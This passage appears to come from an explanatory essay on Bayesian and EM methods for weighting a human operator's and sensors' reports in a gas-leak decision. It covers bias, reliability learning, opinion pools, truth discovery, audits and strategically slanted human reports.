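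A matrix for ten labels has a hundred entries, yet Kerrigan and colleagues could fit the combination using as few as ten images with known answers. They started from a guess that the person was about as accurate as the classifier, then used the images to adjust it.

They also had to correct the classifier's confidence, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. Making the classifier's probabilities too extreme moved the combination's error rate towards the classifier's own, while making them too moderate moved it towards the person's. An operator's influence therefore depends on the sensor's calibration as well as on their own record, and an agent that overrates a detector can ignore a good operator. The tests covered only image labelling and assumed conditional independence, which was roughly true of these images but may be much less true of two sources in the same steam-filled room.

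### A bias of unknown size

Many reports are measurements, such as how far along a pipe a leak is. Suppose a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 m and the operator's has one of 5 m, both errors are normal and independent, and neither source is biased. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

operator's weight = (1/5²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80

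If the sensor puts the leak at 100 m and the operator puts it at 130 m, the combined estimate is 124 m.

The operator may also have a constant bias, perhaps because they count from the wrong pipe support. If the agent knows the bias, it subtracts it and the weight stays at 0.80. If it knows only that the bias averages zero across operators, with a standard deviation of 20 m, the operator's total variance is 5² + 20² = 425. Their weight falls to 0.19 and the estimate to 106 m, even though their reports are as consistent as before, because the agent doesn't know how far off they are.

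Asking the operator to measure again hardly helps, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. The average of *n* reports has a variance of 20² + 5²/*n*, so the operator's weight can't rise above 0.20 however many reports they give. An agent that treated ten reports as ten independent measurements with a 5 m error would give the operator a weight of 0.98.

One checked report helps far more. Suppose a repair crew finds that the operator's previous estimate was 18 m too high. The agent can now expect a bias of about 17 m, with a remaining variance of about 24. After the agent subtracts 17 m from the operator's next report, that report has a variance of about 49 and gets a weight of 0.67.

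### Accuracy that the agent doesn't know

The agent may be unsure about accuracy in the same way. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be a careful observer who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right 50% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. One report of a leak has a likelihood ratio equal to the average chance of being right over the average chance of being wrong:

(0.9 + 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 2.3

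If the operator inspects the room a second time, makes a fresh judgement and again reports a leak, it is tempting to multiply by 2.3 again and get 5.4. But both reports come from the same person, so they are either both careful or both guesses. The agent has to work out the chance of two reports for each kind of operator before averaging:

(0.9² + 0.5²) / (0.1² + 0.5²) = 1.06 / 0.26 = 4.1

The gap widens with more reports. Five in agreement have a ratio of 20, while multiplying 2.3 by itself five times gives 69.

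An agent can make this mistake without noticing if it stores one probability for the leak and another for the operator being careful. Starting from even odds of a leak, the first report raises the probability of a leak to 0.70 and leaves the probability that the operator is careful at 0.50. If the agent keeps only those two numbers, it will give the second report a ratio of 2.3 again. It will have lost the information that the operator has a 0.64 chance of being careful if there is a leak, but only a 0.17 chance if there isn't. To get the correct combined ratio of 4.1, the agent has to keep the probabilities of all four combinations of leak or no leak and careful operator or guesser.

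If the operator's second report contradicts the first, the two cancel out as evidence about the leak. But careful observers rarely contradict themselves, so the probability that this operator is careful falls from 0.50 to 0.26.

The same method works for instruments. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) describes a version of Bayesian fusion that adds a variable for whether a reading is spurious. This variable can depend on both the reading and the true state.

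### Learning reliability from outcomes

If someone later checks what happened, the agent can use a person's record to estimate how often their reports are correct. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Each correct report adds 1 to α, each wrong one adds 1 to β, and the expected accuracy is α / (α + β). An operator who starts at α = β = 2 and then gets eight reports right and two wrong has an expected accuracy of 10/14, or about 0.71.

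In the gas leak example, the agent must count the operator's errors separately for leaks and for other cases, and leaks are scarce. Suppose the operator has missed one of the five leaks on record, and the agent started by treating every miss rate as equally likely (α = β = 1). The expected miss rate is then 2/7, or 0.29. If the operator still correctly reports "no leak" 90% of the time when there is none, the probability of a leak after an alarm and a "no leak" report is 0.24, which is just low enough for the agent to keep the plant running. However, there is a 42% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.30, the point at which the agent should stop the plant. This uncertainty doesn't affect a single decision, which depends only on the expected rate, but it gives the agent good reason to want more data.

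The agent also learns the outcomes of only some reports. If the plant keeps running after a report of "no leak" and nobody inspects the compressor, a small missed leak is never counted, and the operator looks more accurate than they are.

*Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (Seo and Kia, 2023) presents a method that updates an operator's estimated reliability without waiting for a confirmed outcome. In the simulations, three drones with cameras track a moving target while two operators watch the video and draw a loop around the target on a screen. The method divides the area into 400 points and gives each a probability of being the target's position. It represents each operator's reliability with a Beta distribution that starts at α = β = 2. When an operator draws a loop, the method combines it with the drones' measurements to update these probabilities, then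 updates the operator's reliability according to how much of the resulting probability lies inside the loop.

Across 100 simulated runs, the operators helped most when the drones lost the target. When the drones detected the target 80% of the time, adding about ten sketches reduced the typical error only from 0.390 m to 0.375 m. When the drones lost the target seven times, for two to four seconds each, the sketches reduced the error from 0.647 m to 0.480 m.

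The reliability scores are less convincing. They measure agreement with the fused estimate, which already includes the operator's sketch. An operator who is right when all the drones are wrong can therefore get a lower score. This hardly arose in the simulations, because at least 99.95% of the probability always lay inside the loop.

Seo and Kia also found that an operator who drew large but correct loops lost reliability. This happens because the formula counts a loop around ten points as ten separate claims, of which at most one can be true. With the simulation's settings, one correct loop of that size lowers the expected reliability from 0.50 to 0.39. Seo and Kia regard this as a fair reflection of the operator's performance, but a large loop may only mean that the operator was honest about being unsure. With the same starting values, the published formula even makes each point inside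 the loop slightly less likely relative to the points outside, by a factor of 0.91, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in the simulations.

### Opinion pools

Seo and Kia also give each source a fixed weight, 3/13 for a drone and 2/13 for an operator, and raise its likelihood to that power. The five sources' weights add up to 1. If the sources' errors are conditionally independent, as the method assumes, every likelihood should have a weight of 1. Fractional weights come from a different approach, the opinion pool, which merges the sources' probabilities without modelling how they arose. *A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Stone and considers its two main forms. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight,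 multiplies them, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the gas leak, the alarm alone gives a leak probability of 0.50. The operator's "no leak" alone, starting from the 10% prior, gives 0.024, or odds of 2 to 81. With equal weights the rules disagree:

| Rule | Calculation | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (0.50 + 0.024) / 2 | 0.26 |
| Logarithmic pool | odds = √(1 × 2/81) | 0.14 |
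| Bayes' rule | odds = (1 × 2/81) / (1/9) | 0.18 |

The linear pool would stop the plant and the other two would keep it running. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, show why the last line is correct for sources that share a prior and have conditionally independent evidence. Both probabilities already include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and the agent has to divide it out once. The logarithmic pool counts the prior once but gives each report only half its strength, which would be right if both sources had seen the same evidence.

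The linear pool suits cases where one source has the right probabilities but the agent doesn't know which. Each source's weight is then the chance that it is the right one. The linear pool is also safer when a source overstates its certainty. If the operator puts the probability of a leak at exactly zero, the logarithmic pool returns zero whatever the detector shows, which Koliander and colleagues call the "veto property". The linear pool would still give 0.25. The logarithmic pool has the advantage when new evidence reaches everyone, because the agent gets the same answer whether it pools before or after the update, which is generally not true of the linear pool.

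On a yes-or-no question, neither pool can give a higher confidence than its most confident source does. If two independent sources each start from a 10% prior and reach 80%, both pools give 80%, while Bayes' rule gives 99%.

Koliander and colleagues list several ways to set the weights, including by a source's record of predictions and its closeness to the other sources. Closeness is a poor guide for an eyewitness, whose report matters most when nobody else has seen the same thing. A positive weight also can't correct a bias or reverse a report. If an agent knows roughly how its operator errs, pooling doesn't use that knowledge. Pooling is a reasonable fallback when the agent has only two probabilities of unknown origin.

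### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to Bayesian weighting is that the agent rarely has the probabilities it needs, since operators don't come with measured error rates. Lore, Sweet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering*, note that suitable models of a person's reports can be learned from data. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) describes models, fitted to calibration data, that give the probability of a phrase for each target position. But there is no such data for a new teammate, and even an experienced one may never have reported a real leak. Grünwald and Halpern concede that the probabilities in a protocol are often unclear, and that sometimes nobody can list the possible reports until one arrives.

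One solution is to estimate a person's error patterns partly from those of similar people. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and colleagues, 2014) does this for online workers who have labelled only a few items. Its model sorts workers into groups, such as experts, novices and spammers, and assumes that members of a group have similar confusion matrices. A newcomer joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. The model infers the groups from the labels, without confirmed answers. According to Moreno and colleagues, methods that assess each worker separately can do worse than a simple majority vote when labels are few. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) also looked for communities, among people who sorted possible supernovae, and compared the communities' average confusion matrices.

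Suppose two-thirds of a plant's operators are thorough and miss 5% of leaks, and the rest are hasty and miss 50%. A newcomer's expected miss rate is then 20%, the figure in the original example. If the newcomer misses their first leak, the chance that they are hasty rises from 33% to 83%, and their expected miss rate rises to 43%. The agent should then stop the plant after the next alarm even if the newcomer reports "no leak". If they catch the first leak instead, their expected miss rate falls to 14%. Dividing operators into these groups lets the agent learn a lot from one outcome, provided that the newcomer resembles the operators already on record, which a contractor from another industry may not.

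The other reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the agent tries the full range of plausible values and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose it knows only that operators miss between 10% and 25% of leaks and correctly report "no leak" between 80% and 95% of the time. The least reassuring combination gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25 / 0.80, or 0.31. With the 10% prior and the alarm, the probability of a leak is at most 0.24, so the agent can keep the plant running without knowing the operator's exact error rates. But if the prior could be as high as 15%, the probability could reach 0.33, and the agent should find out how common leaks are before it refines its model of the operator.

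The same check works when the protocol is unknown, a problem for which *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes special update rules. In the example of the valve, the flange and the seal, the probability that the valve is leaking lies between 0 and 1/2, however the operator chooses which part to name. If the agent would send someone to the seal first at every value in that range, it doesn't need to know how the operator chooses.

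## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

To apply Bayesian weighting, the agent needs to know how often the operator misses a leak, and usually nobody has checked enough of the operator's reports to say. But if several sources often report on the same events, the agent can try to estimate all their error rates from how they agree and disagree. This method is attractive for an agent with a new teammate because it doesn't require confirmed outcomes.

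### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients when nobody knows the right answers. An agent using it starts with a guess at the truth and counts each source's errors against that guess. It then uses the resulting error rates to work out the probable truth with Bayes' rule, and alternates between these two calculations. This technique is called expectation-maximisation (EM).

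Suppose an infrared camera also watches the compressor room, and the plant has a log of 10,000 occasions on which the detector, the operator and the camera all reported. There are eight possible combinations:

| Detector | Operator | Camera | Occasions | Majority vote | Probability of a leak after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Leak | Leak | 513 | Leak | 0.99 | 0.98 |
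| Leak | Leak | No leak | 297 | Leak | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Leak | No leak | Leak | 207 | Leak | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| No leak | Leak | Leak | 137 | Leak | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Leak | No leak | No leak | 783 | No leak | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No leak | Leak | No leak | 753 | No leak | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| No leak | No leak | Leak | 743 | No leak | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| No leak | No leak | No leak | 6,567 | No leak | 0.00 | 0.00 |

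The agent starts by treating the majority vote as the truth, which gives 1,154 leaks. The operator reported "no leak" for 207 of these, a miss rate of 17.9%, and reported a leak on 753 of the other 8,846 occasions, a false-report rate of 8.5%. The agent calculates the same two rates for the detector and the camera.

It then goes back to each row and applies Bayes' rule with these rates. In the fourth row, the operator and the camera report a leak but the detector is silent. The prior odds are 1,154 to 8,846, or 0.130, and the three likelihood ratios are 0.130 for the silent detector, 9.64 for the operator and 8.84 for the camera:

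odds of a leak = 0.130 × 0.130 × 9.64 × 8.84 = 1.44

This is a probability of 0.59, so in the next round each of those 137 occasions counts as 0.59 of a leak and 0.41 of a non-leak. The operator's estimated miss rate is now 20.7%, which is the sum of the leak probabilities over the occasions when the operator said "no leak", divided by their sum over all occasions.

The agent repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. They settle at a leak rate of 10%, a miss rate of 20% for the operator, 10% for the detector and 30% for the camera, and a false-report rate of 10% for all three. These are exactly the rates that generate the counts in the table, and the agent has found them without anyone inspecting the compressor. It has also overturned one majority vote, in the fourth row, where the final probability of a leak is 0.41 because the detector rarely misses leaks.

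### Social sensing and truth discovery

In social sensing, members of the public report on conditions around them. Wang's example is campaigns in which people record where they see litter in public parks. Wang, Kaplan and colleagues applied expectation maximization (EM) to such reports, because the sources are less reliable than calibrated sensors and nobody knows beforehand how likely each one is to be right. Their method estimates whether each reported event is real and how often each person reports real events and false ones.

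"Truth discovery" is the broader name for estimating facts and reliability together, and much of the early work dealt with websites that contradict one another. Ouyang, Srivastava and colleagues describe several of these methods in *Truth Discovery in Crowdsourced Detection of Spatial Events*. Truth Finder repeatedly updates its scores for claims and sources, raising a claim's score when trusted sources support it and a source's score when its claims are believable. In Investment, sources "invest" their credibility in their claims and receive a share of the belief those claims attract.

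An agent should be wary of methods that give each source a single score, because leaks are rare. In the table, the operator agrees with the detector 81.2% of the time. Someone who never looked and always reported "no leak" would agree with it 82% of the time and so get a better score. Dawid and Skene's method avoids this mistake by estimating separate error rates for leaks and for other cases, which would show that this person misses every leak.

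### Counting what the data can settle

The algorithm always produces some set of error rates, even when the data can't determine them. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for each unknown. A quick first test is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities the data provide.

With only the detector and the operator, there are four combinations of reports. Their frequencies have to add up to 1, so the log provides three free numbers. The agent has five unknowns, namely the leak rate and two error rates for each source. Three numbers can't fix five unknowns, and the example shows how badly this can turn out. Out of every 1,000 occasions, both sources report a leak on 81, only the detector on 99, only the operator on 89, and neither on 731. At least three quite different explanations fit these counts perfectly:

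| Explanation | Leak rate | Leaks the detector catches | Detector's false alarms | Leaks the operator catches | Operator's false reports | Probability of a leak after an alarm and "no leak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sometimes err | 10% | 90% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.18 |
| The operator never errs | 17% | 48% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| The detector never errs | 18% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 11% | 1 |

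When the operator and the detector disagree, the probability of a leak can be anything from 0 to 1, and a longer log wouldn't narrow that range. With only one operator and one detector, the agent therefore can't judge which is more reliable without outside knowledge, such as the detector's calibration sheet.

Adding the camera gives eight combinations and seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the leak rate and two error rates for each of three sources. To see why this is enough, let π be the leak rate, and let *s* be the gap between how often a source reports a leak when there is one and how often it does so when there isn't. If errors are conditionally independent, any two sources both report a leak more often than chance would suggest, by this amount:

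P(both report a leak) − P(one does) × P(the other does) = π(1 − π) × *s*₁ × *s*₂

For the detector and the operator, this is 0.081 − 0.18 × 0.17 = 0.0504. With two sources, the agent knows only this product and can't separate its factors. With three, it has three such products, and it can combine them so that the other sources' gaps cancel:

0.0504 × 0.0378 / 0.0432 = 0.0441 = π(1 − π) × *s*², where *s* is the operator's gap

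How often all three report a leak then determines that π is 0.10, so the operator's gap is 0.7. Since the operator reports a leak 17% of the time overall, they must report one 80% of the time when there is a leak and 10% of the time when there isn't.

In 1980, the biostatisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found a way to estimate reliability from only two sources. Their method uses two diagnostic tests on two groups of patients with different disease rates. Each group provides three free numbers, so there are six in total, the same as the number of unknowns (one disease rate for each group and two error rates for each test).

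A plant could do the same with two compressor rooms. Suppose the same operator and the same type of detector cover both rooms, and leaks are present 40% of the time in the second. If the operator never erred, the detector would have to catch 48% of leaks in the first room and 77% in the second to fit the counts. That conflicts with the design's assumption that the detector's error rates are the same in both rooms.

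Having as many observed numbers as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient. Both designs also require conditional independence, so they fail if the sources err together. For example, if the camera simply relayed the detector's signal, EM would estimate that neither device ever errs and that the operator misses 55% of leaks. Each source must also provide some evidence about leaks. A camera that reports them at random adds four numbers to the log, but these don't help estimate the other sources' reliability. Finally, the leak rate can't be 0 or 1.

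The agent must also assume that the sources are better than chance, because every set of frequencies has a second explanation in which the leaks and the non-leaks change places. In the example, the second explanation is that 90% of occasions are leaks and all three sources are usually wrong. Assuming that a source is better than chance is usually safe for a gas detector, but the need for this assumption means that agreement alone can't reveal that most of the sources are reporting the opposite of the truth.

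Hui and Walter's design also requires the leak rates in the two rooms to differ while the error rates stay the same. In practice, whatever makes leaks more common may also make them easier to notice. An old compressor may leak more often and more loudly, so the operator would miss fewer of its leaks. There would still be six equations for six unknowns, but the estimates would be wrong.

### When silence may mean absence

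This section has so far assumed that every source reports on every occasion. But people on the spot often report only when they see something, and their silence could mean that they saw nothing or that they weren't there. Ouyang and colleagues study this problem with reports of road features such as potholes. If the software ignores silence, it has only positive reports, which never conflict, so it accepts every reported pothole as real. If it counts silence as "no pothole", it rejects real potholes on quiet roads because few people drove past them.

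The model therefore adds a hidden variable for whether each person visited each place. It gives every participant three rates: how often they report a real event when present, how often they report a false one when present, and how often they report anything when absent. One version estimates the chance of a visit from how popular the place is. Another also uses the places visited by people with similar movements.

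The same reasoning applies to the compressor room. Let *g* be the probability that the operator was in the room, and assume that they never report on a room they aren't in. With the usual rates of 80% and 10%, the likelihood ratio of their silence is:

(1 − 0.8*g*) / (1 − 0.1*g*)

If the operator was certainly there, this ratio is 2/9, the same as for an explicit "no leak". At *g* = 0.5 it rises to 0.63, so silence after an alarm lowers the probability of a leak only from 0.50 to 0.39, and the agent should still stop the plant. Silence justifies keeping the plant running only if *g* is above 0.87. A badge reader on the door may therefore help the agent more than a better estimate of the operator's eyesight.

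Ouyang and colleagues tested their model by using the GPS traces of taxis in San Francisco and Rome to locate traffic lights. A taxi that waited in one place for 15 to 120 seconds automatically generated a report of a traffic light there. They checked 100 locations in each test area against street-level photographs. In one part of San Francisco, majority voting found a tenth of the traffic lights and had an F-measure of 0.18. Wang and colleagues' method, with silence counted as "no", scored 0.59, and the best version of the new model scored 0.95. In part of Rome, where more of the taxis passed the locations, the scores were closer together, at 0.75, 0.81 and 0.89 respectively.

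These are strong results on the problem of absence, but they show little about human judgement. No driver decided whether there was a traffic light, so the errors came from driving habits and traffic. The model also relied on GPS traces from 100 or 200 other taxis to estimate how likely a driver was to visit each place. An agent would need similar records of where operators usually go.

### Asking people to settle disagreements in Dublin

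Artikis, Weidlich and colleagues built this kind of learning into a complex event processing (CEP) system for Dublin traffic (*Heterogeneous Stream Processing and Crowdsourcing for Urban Traffic Management*, 2014). Buses sent their position and whether they were in congestion, while sensors at junctions measured traffic flow and density. One rule produces a "disagree" event when a bus near a junction and the sensors there differ on whether there is congestion.

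The system then asks volunteers near the junction what they can see. If their combined answer contradicts the bus within a set time, a rule marks the bus as "noisy" and the engine ignores its congestion reports. The engine starts using them again when the bus next agrees with the road sensors or when volunteers confirm its report in a later dispute. This is a crude measure of reliability, since the engine either fully accepts a bus's reports or ignores them, but it is easy to run on a fast data stream and lets a source recover after a temporary fault.

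Artikis and colleagues treat the volunteers as "imperfect experts" and estimate their reliability with an online version of EM, which updates the estimates after each query without going back over the whole log. The system uses these estimates to weight people's answers and to choose whom to ask next.

The bus and road-sensor data were real and came from Dublin, but the volunteers in the test of the reliability estimates were probably simulated. Artikis and colleagues plotted the error of each person's estimated reliability over as many as 1,000 queries. To calculate that error, they needed each person's true reliability, which is easy to know in a simulation but hardly possible to know for passers-by. The test therefore supports the arithmetic of online EM, but it is weak evidence that people at a junction answer as the model assumes.

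In the Dublin system, unlike in the compressor room, several people can look at the same junction, which makes it possible to grade them by comparing their answers.

### The lone operator

When an operator works alone, there may be few occasions on which both the operator and other sources report. Suppose the operator, the detector and the camera have all reported on 50 occasions. With a leak rate of 10%, about five of these were leaks. Even if the agent knew which five, its estimate of a 20% miss rate would have a standard error of 18 percentage points. Agreement alone gives the agent less information than knowing which occasions were leaks, so its estimate would be even less precise.

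The operator's reports overlap least with the sensors' where the operator is most useful. No instrument in the room can confirm that a contractor is welding under the detector, so reports like this never enter the comparison. A correct report may even lower the operator's estimated reliability. If a leak is behind a partition, where the operator can see it but the detector and camera can't pick it up, only the operator will report it. In the table, a leak that only the operator reports has a final probability of 0.03, so EM counts nearly all such reports as the operator's errors. Seo and Kia's drone system had a similar weakness.

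A record from routine events may also not apply to rare ones. From three hundred rounds on which everyone agreed that nothing was leaking, the agent could learn that the operator seldom raises a false alarm. It would learn almost nothing about how often the operator misses a leak, which it needs to know when the operator reports "no leak" after an alarm.

Shafer was willing to judge a witness's reliability on one subject by their record on others. That seems reasonable for general traits such as care and honesty, but much less convincing for a skill such as recognising a faint hiss over compressor noise, which an operator can lack despite years of accurate reports about valves.

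### Audits, seeded checks and pooling

The obvious remedy is to audit some reports by sending someone to inspect the compressor after the operator has reported. The choice of which reports to audit matters a great deal. In the example, the operator says "no leak" on 830 of 1,000 occasions, and 20 of those reports are wrong. Auditing 100 of the 830 at random would find only two or three missed leaks. Auditing only the 99 that contradict an alarm would find 18, but it would overstate how often the operator misses a leak, because about 18% of these reports are wrong, compared with about 2% of all "no leak" reports.

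If the agent audits only the alarms where the operator disagreed with the detector, every leak the auditors find is one the operator missed, and the miss rate appears to be 100%. The agent should audit all 180 alarms, including those where the operator agreed. The auditors would then find 90 leaks, of which the operator missed 18, giving the correct miss rate of 20%. The estimate will still be too low if the leaks that set off the detector are also the easiest for a person to notice, so the agent also needs a few random audits of quiet periods.

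Audits also have to happen while the facts can still be checked. Zygouras, Panagiotou and colleagues (2016), in *An Active Learning Framework Incorporating User Input For Mining Urban Data*, point out that nobody can say whether a given road was congested ten weeks ago. Their system for Dublin's traffic data can ask only a limited number of questions and must decide immediately whether to ask about each new reading. It asks when its classifier's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which it sets according to the number of questions, the time available and how long an answer takes. This works well for training a traffic classifier, but an agent that chose its audits this way would grade the operator mainly on hard cases and would have to correct for that.

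Seeded checks avoid the wait for real leaks. The plant stages events whose true state it knows, for example by releasing a harmless tracer gas, and mixes them in with ordinary work. Crowdsourcing platforms do the same with "gold questions" that have known answers. The agent can then apply the Beta updating described earlier to the known outcomes. If the operator misses four of 20 staged leaks, and the agent began by treating every miss rate as equally likely, the expected miss rate is 23%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Collecting 20 real leaks would take about 200 ordinary occasions, and somebody would have to check every occasion. The estimate from staged leaks may be too low if operators recognise a drill and look harder than usual, or if the tracer is easier to notice than the gas.

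Pooling fills gaps in one operator's record with other operators' records, as with the groups of thorough and hasty operators in the previous section. It can supply the miss rate for rare leaks that no single operator has encountered often enough to estimate it, but it can't show whether this operator is unusual. To find that out, the plant could send a second person into the room with the operator for a few weeks and have both report to the agent without conferring. The two people and the detector would then be three sources, enough to estimate the seven unknowns, provided that the two people don't tend to miss the same leaks.

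All these methods assume that the operator reports in the same way whether or not a particular report matters to them. An operator who knows how the agent estimates reliability could build up a good record on routine rounds and exploit it later.

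## Reports chosen to influence the decision

A report that an operator chooses for its effect on the decision has no fixed reliability. For example, an operator who hides a leak to avoid a stoppage would have no reason to hide it from a repair crew that only wanted to know which tools to bring.

### Operators who want to keep the plant running

Suppose half of the operators always say "no leak" to avoid a stoppage, while the other half report honestly with the usual error rates, and the agent can't tell which kind it is dealing with. When there is a leak, all of the first group and 20% of the honest group say "no leak", which makes 60% overall. When there is no leak, 95% of operators say so. The likelihood ratio of "no leak" is therefore 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63. After an alarm, the report leaves the probability of a leak at 0.39, instead of the 0.18 it would be if every operator were honest,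 so the agent should stop the plant.

A report of "leak" is as strong evidence as before. Only honest operators make it, and across all operators it occurs in 40% of leaks and 5% of other cases, so its likelihood ratio is still 8. The agent can give this report against interest full weight, though it will hear it half as often.

If a share *q* of operators always say "no leak", the ratio of that report is:

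(0.2 + 0.8*q*) / (0.9 + 0.1*q*)

After an alarm, the report can keep the plant running only if this ratio is below 1/3, which requires *q* to be below 0.3 / 2.3, or about 13%.

| Share who always say "no leak" | Likelihood ratio of "no leak" | Probability of a leak after an alarm and "no leak" | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.18 | Keep running |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.24 | Keep running |
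| 13% | 0.33 | 0.25 | Either |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.30 | Stop |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.39 | Stop |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | Stop |

When more than 13% of operators are interested, the agent should stop the plant after every alarm, whatever the operator says. The interested operators then gain nothing by lying. As a group, they would do better if they lied less often and the agent believed them, but once the agent believed "no leak", each of them would gain by saying it every time. The agent therefore can't benefit from what the honest operators know. Its average loss per alarm is 1 if it always stops the plant, compared with 0.85 if all operators are honest and it trusts them. If half of the operators were interested and the agent still trusted "no leak", it would lose about 1.4 per alarm, which is more than if it ignored operators altogether.

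The truthfulness correction in Dempster-Shafer theory can describe this one-sided habit, but only with a probability that someone has fixed in advance.

### Pressure, blame and distrust

Operators can slant a report without meaning harm. A supervisor who asks about every lost hour may lead an operator to dismiss a faint smell.

Fear of blame can push operators toward either report. If the plant punishes people for missed leaks, half of the operators might always say "leak" to be safe. The ratio of "leak" would then drop from 8 to 1.6, while "no leak" would keep its ratio of 2/9 and could still prevent a stoppage. The agent therefore needs to know which mistake operators fear being blamed for before it can tell which report to discount.

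An operator who thinks the agent stops the plant too readily may also say "no leak" more firmly than what they saw justifies. If they do this because they distrust the detector, their report is partly an opinion about the alarm, so the report and the alarm are no longer conditionally independent. People may also lie to a system they don't trust with personal information, as Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort note in *Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (2014).

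Such pressure often affects a whole shift at once, which makes extra witnesses less useful. Suppose three operators inspect the room separately after an alarm and all say "no leak". If each independently has a 50% chance of being under pressure, the probability of a leak drops to 0.20 and the agent can keep the plant running. If the pressure instead affects either all three or none, with a 50% chance of each, the probability is 0.37, hardly lower than after a single report.

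### How much cheap talk can convey

Operators and agents rarely want opposite things, since neither wants a compressor to leak, for example. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a report can convey when the two sides' interests are similar but not identical. In their model, the sender knows the true state and the receiver chooses the action. The report is "cheap talk", meaning that it affects the two sides only through what the receiver does in response.

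Suppose the true state is the compressor's highest safe load, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The operator knows the safe load, and the agent sets the actual load. The agent's target is the safe load, while the operator's target is 0.1 above it. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual load and that side's target.

The operator can't credibly report an exact figure. If the agent took the figure at face value, the operator would add 0.1 to it. With a fixed bias, the agent could simply subtract 0.1, but this operator would respond by adding 0.2. The operator can still credibly say whether the safe load is "low" or "high". Let *m* be the boundary between the two. The agent's best response is the middle of the range it hears, which is *m*/2 for "low" and (1 + *m*)/2 for "high". An operator exactly at the boundary must have no preference between these two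 loads, so the load they want has to lie halfway between them:

*m* + 0.1 = (2*m* + 1) / 4, which gives *m* = 0.3

The agent therefore sets a load of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An operator who knows that the safe load is 0.25 wants 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they truthfully say "low".

For any bias *b*, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches 0, so every operator says "high" and the report carries no information. More precise reports require a smaller bias. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that in this case *p* different messages are possible only if the bias is below 1 / (2*p*(*p* − 1)). Three messages require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows only two.

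Hearing just "low" or "high" cuts the agent's average loss from 0.083, with no report, to 0.031. The operator would also do better if they could commit to telling the truth, because their own average loss is 0.041 with the two words and would be 0.01 with exact, honest figures. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, makes this point about senders in general. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the agent ignores the operator and the operator has no reason to say anything meaningful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

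When the agent has only two actions, a moderate bias may do no harm. Suppose an operator and the agent each lose 4 from an unattended leak, but the operator loses 3 from a stoppage and the agent loses 1. The operator then wants to stop the plant only if the probability of a leak is above 0.75. If they see signs of a leak after an alarm, the probability is 0.89, so they want the plant stopped and report what they saw. They would start hiding leaks only if they lost more than about 3.6 from a stoppage. The agent should therefore consider whether the operator's stake is large enough to change their report, not just whether they have one.

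People also tend to be more honest than the theory predicts. In the experiments that *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises, senders revealed more than purely self-interested senders would, while receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders for whom lying itself has a downside. In the gas leak example, if half the operators are under pressure but fewer than about 26% of those give in, a report of "no leak" can still keep the plant running.

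### A strategic source beside an honest one

The agent in the compressor room also has a detector with no stake in the decision. Farokhi and colleagues studied this combination. In their model, one strategic sensor knows the true value exactly and tries to make the receiver's estimate equal that value plus a private "wish". The receiver also gets reports from an honest but noisy channel, and tries to minimize the mean squared error of its estimate. The true value, the wish and the noise are all normally distributed with mean zero. The sensor commits in advance to a rule for composing its messages, and the receiver knows the rule but not the wish.

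The receiver always gains by listening to the sensor. It would ignore a message with no truth in it, so the sensor has to include some truth to convey what it wants, but complete honesty is never the sensor's best strategy.

For example, suppose the true value and the wish are independent, each with a variance of 1. With no information, the receiver's error is 1. If the strategic sensor is the only source, its best message has 1.6 parts truth to one part wish, and the error drops to 0.28. An honest channel with a noise variance of 1 would leave an error of 0.5 on its own. When the receiver has both sources, the sensor's best mix becomes two parts truth to one part wish, and the error falls to 0.17. The honest channel adds information and also makes the strategic message more truthful.

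Adding strategic sensors makes the estimate worse, at least in the equilibrium that Farokhi and colleagues found. The error is 0.28 with one sensor, 0.43 with two and 0.79 with ten. The receiver averages the messages, so each of ten sensors has only a tenth of the influence and exaggerates its wish tenfold to compensate. The model assumes that the sensors report at the same time, that their wishes are independent, and that everyone knows how many sensors there are. It has no honest channel, and each message must be "affine", here a weighted sum of the truth and the sensor's wish.

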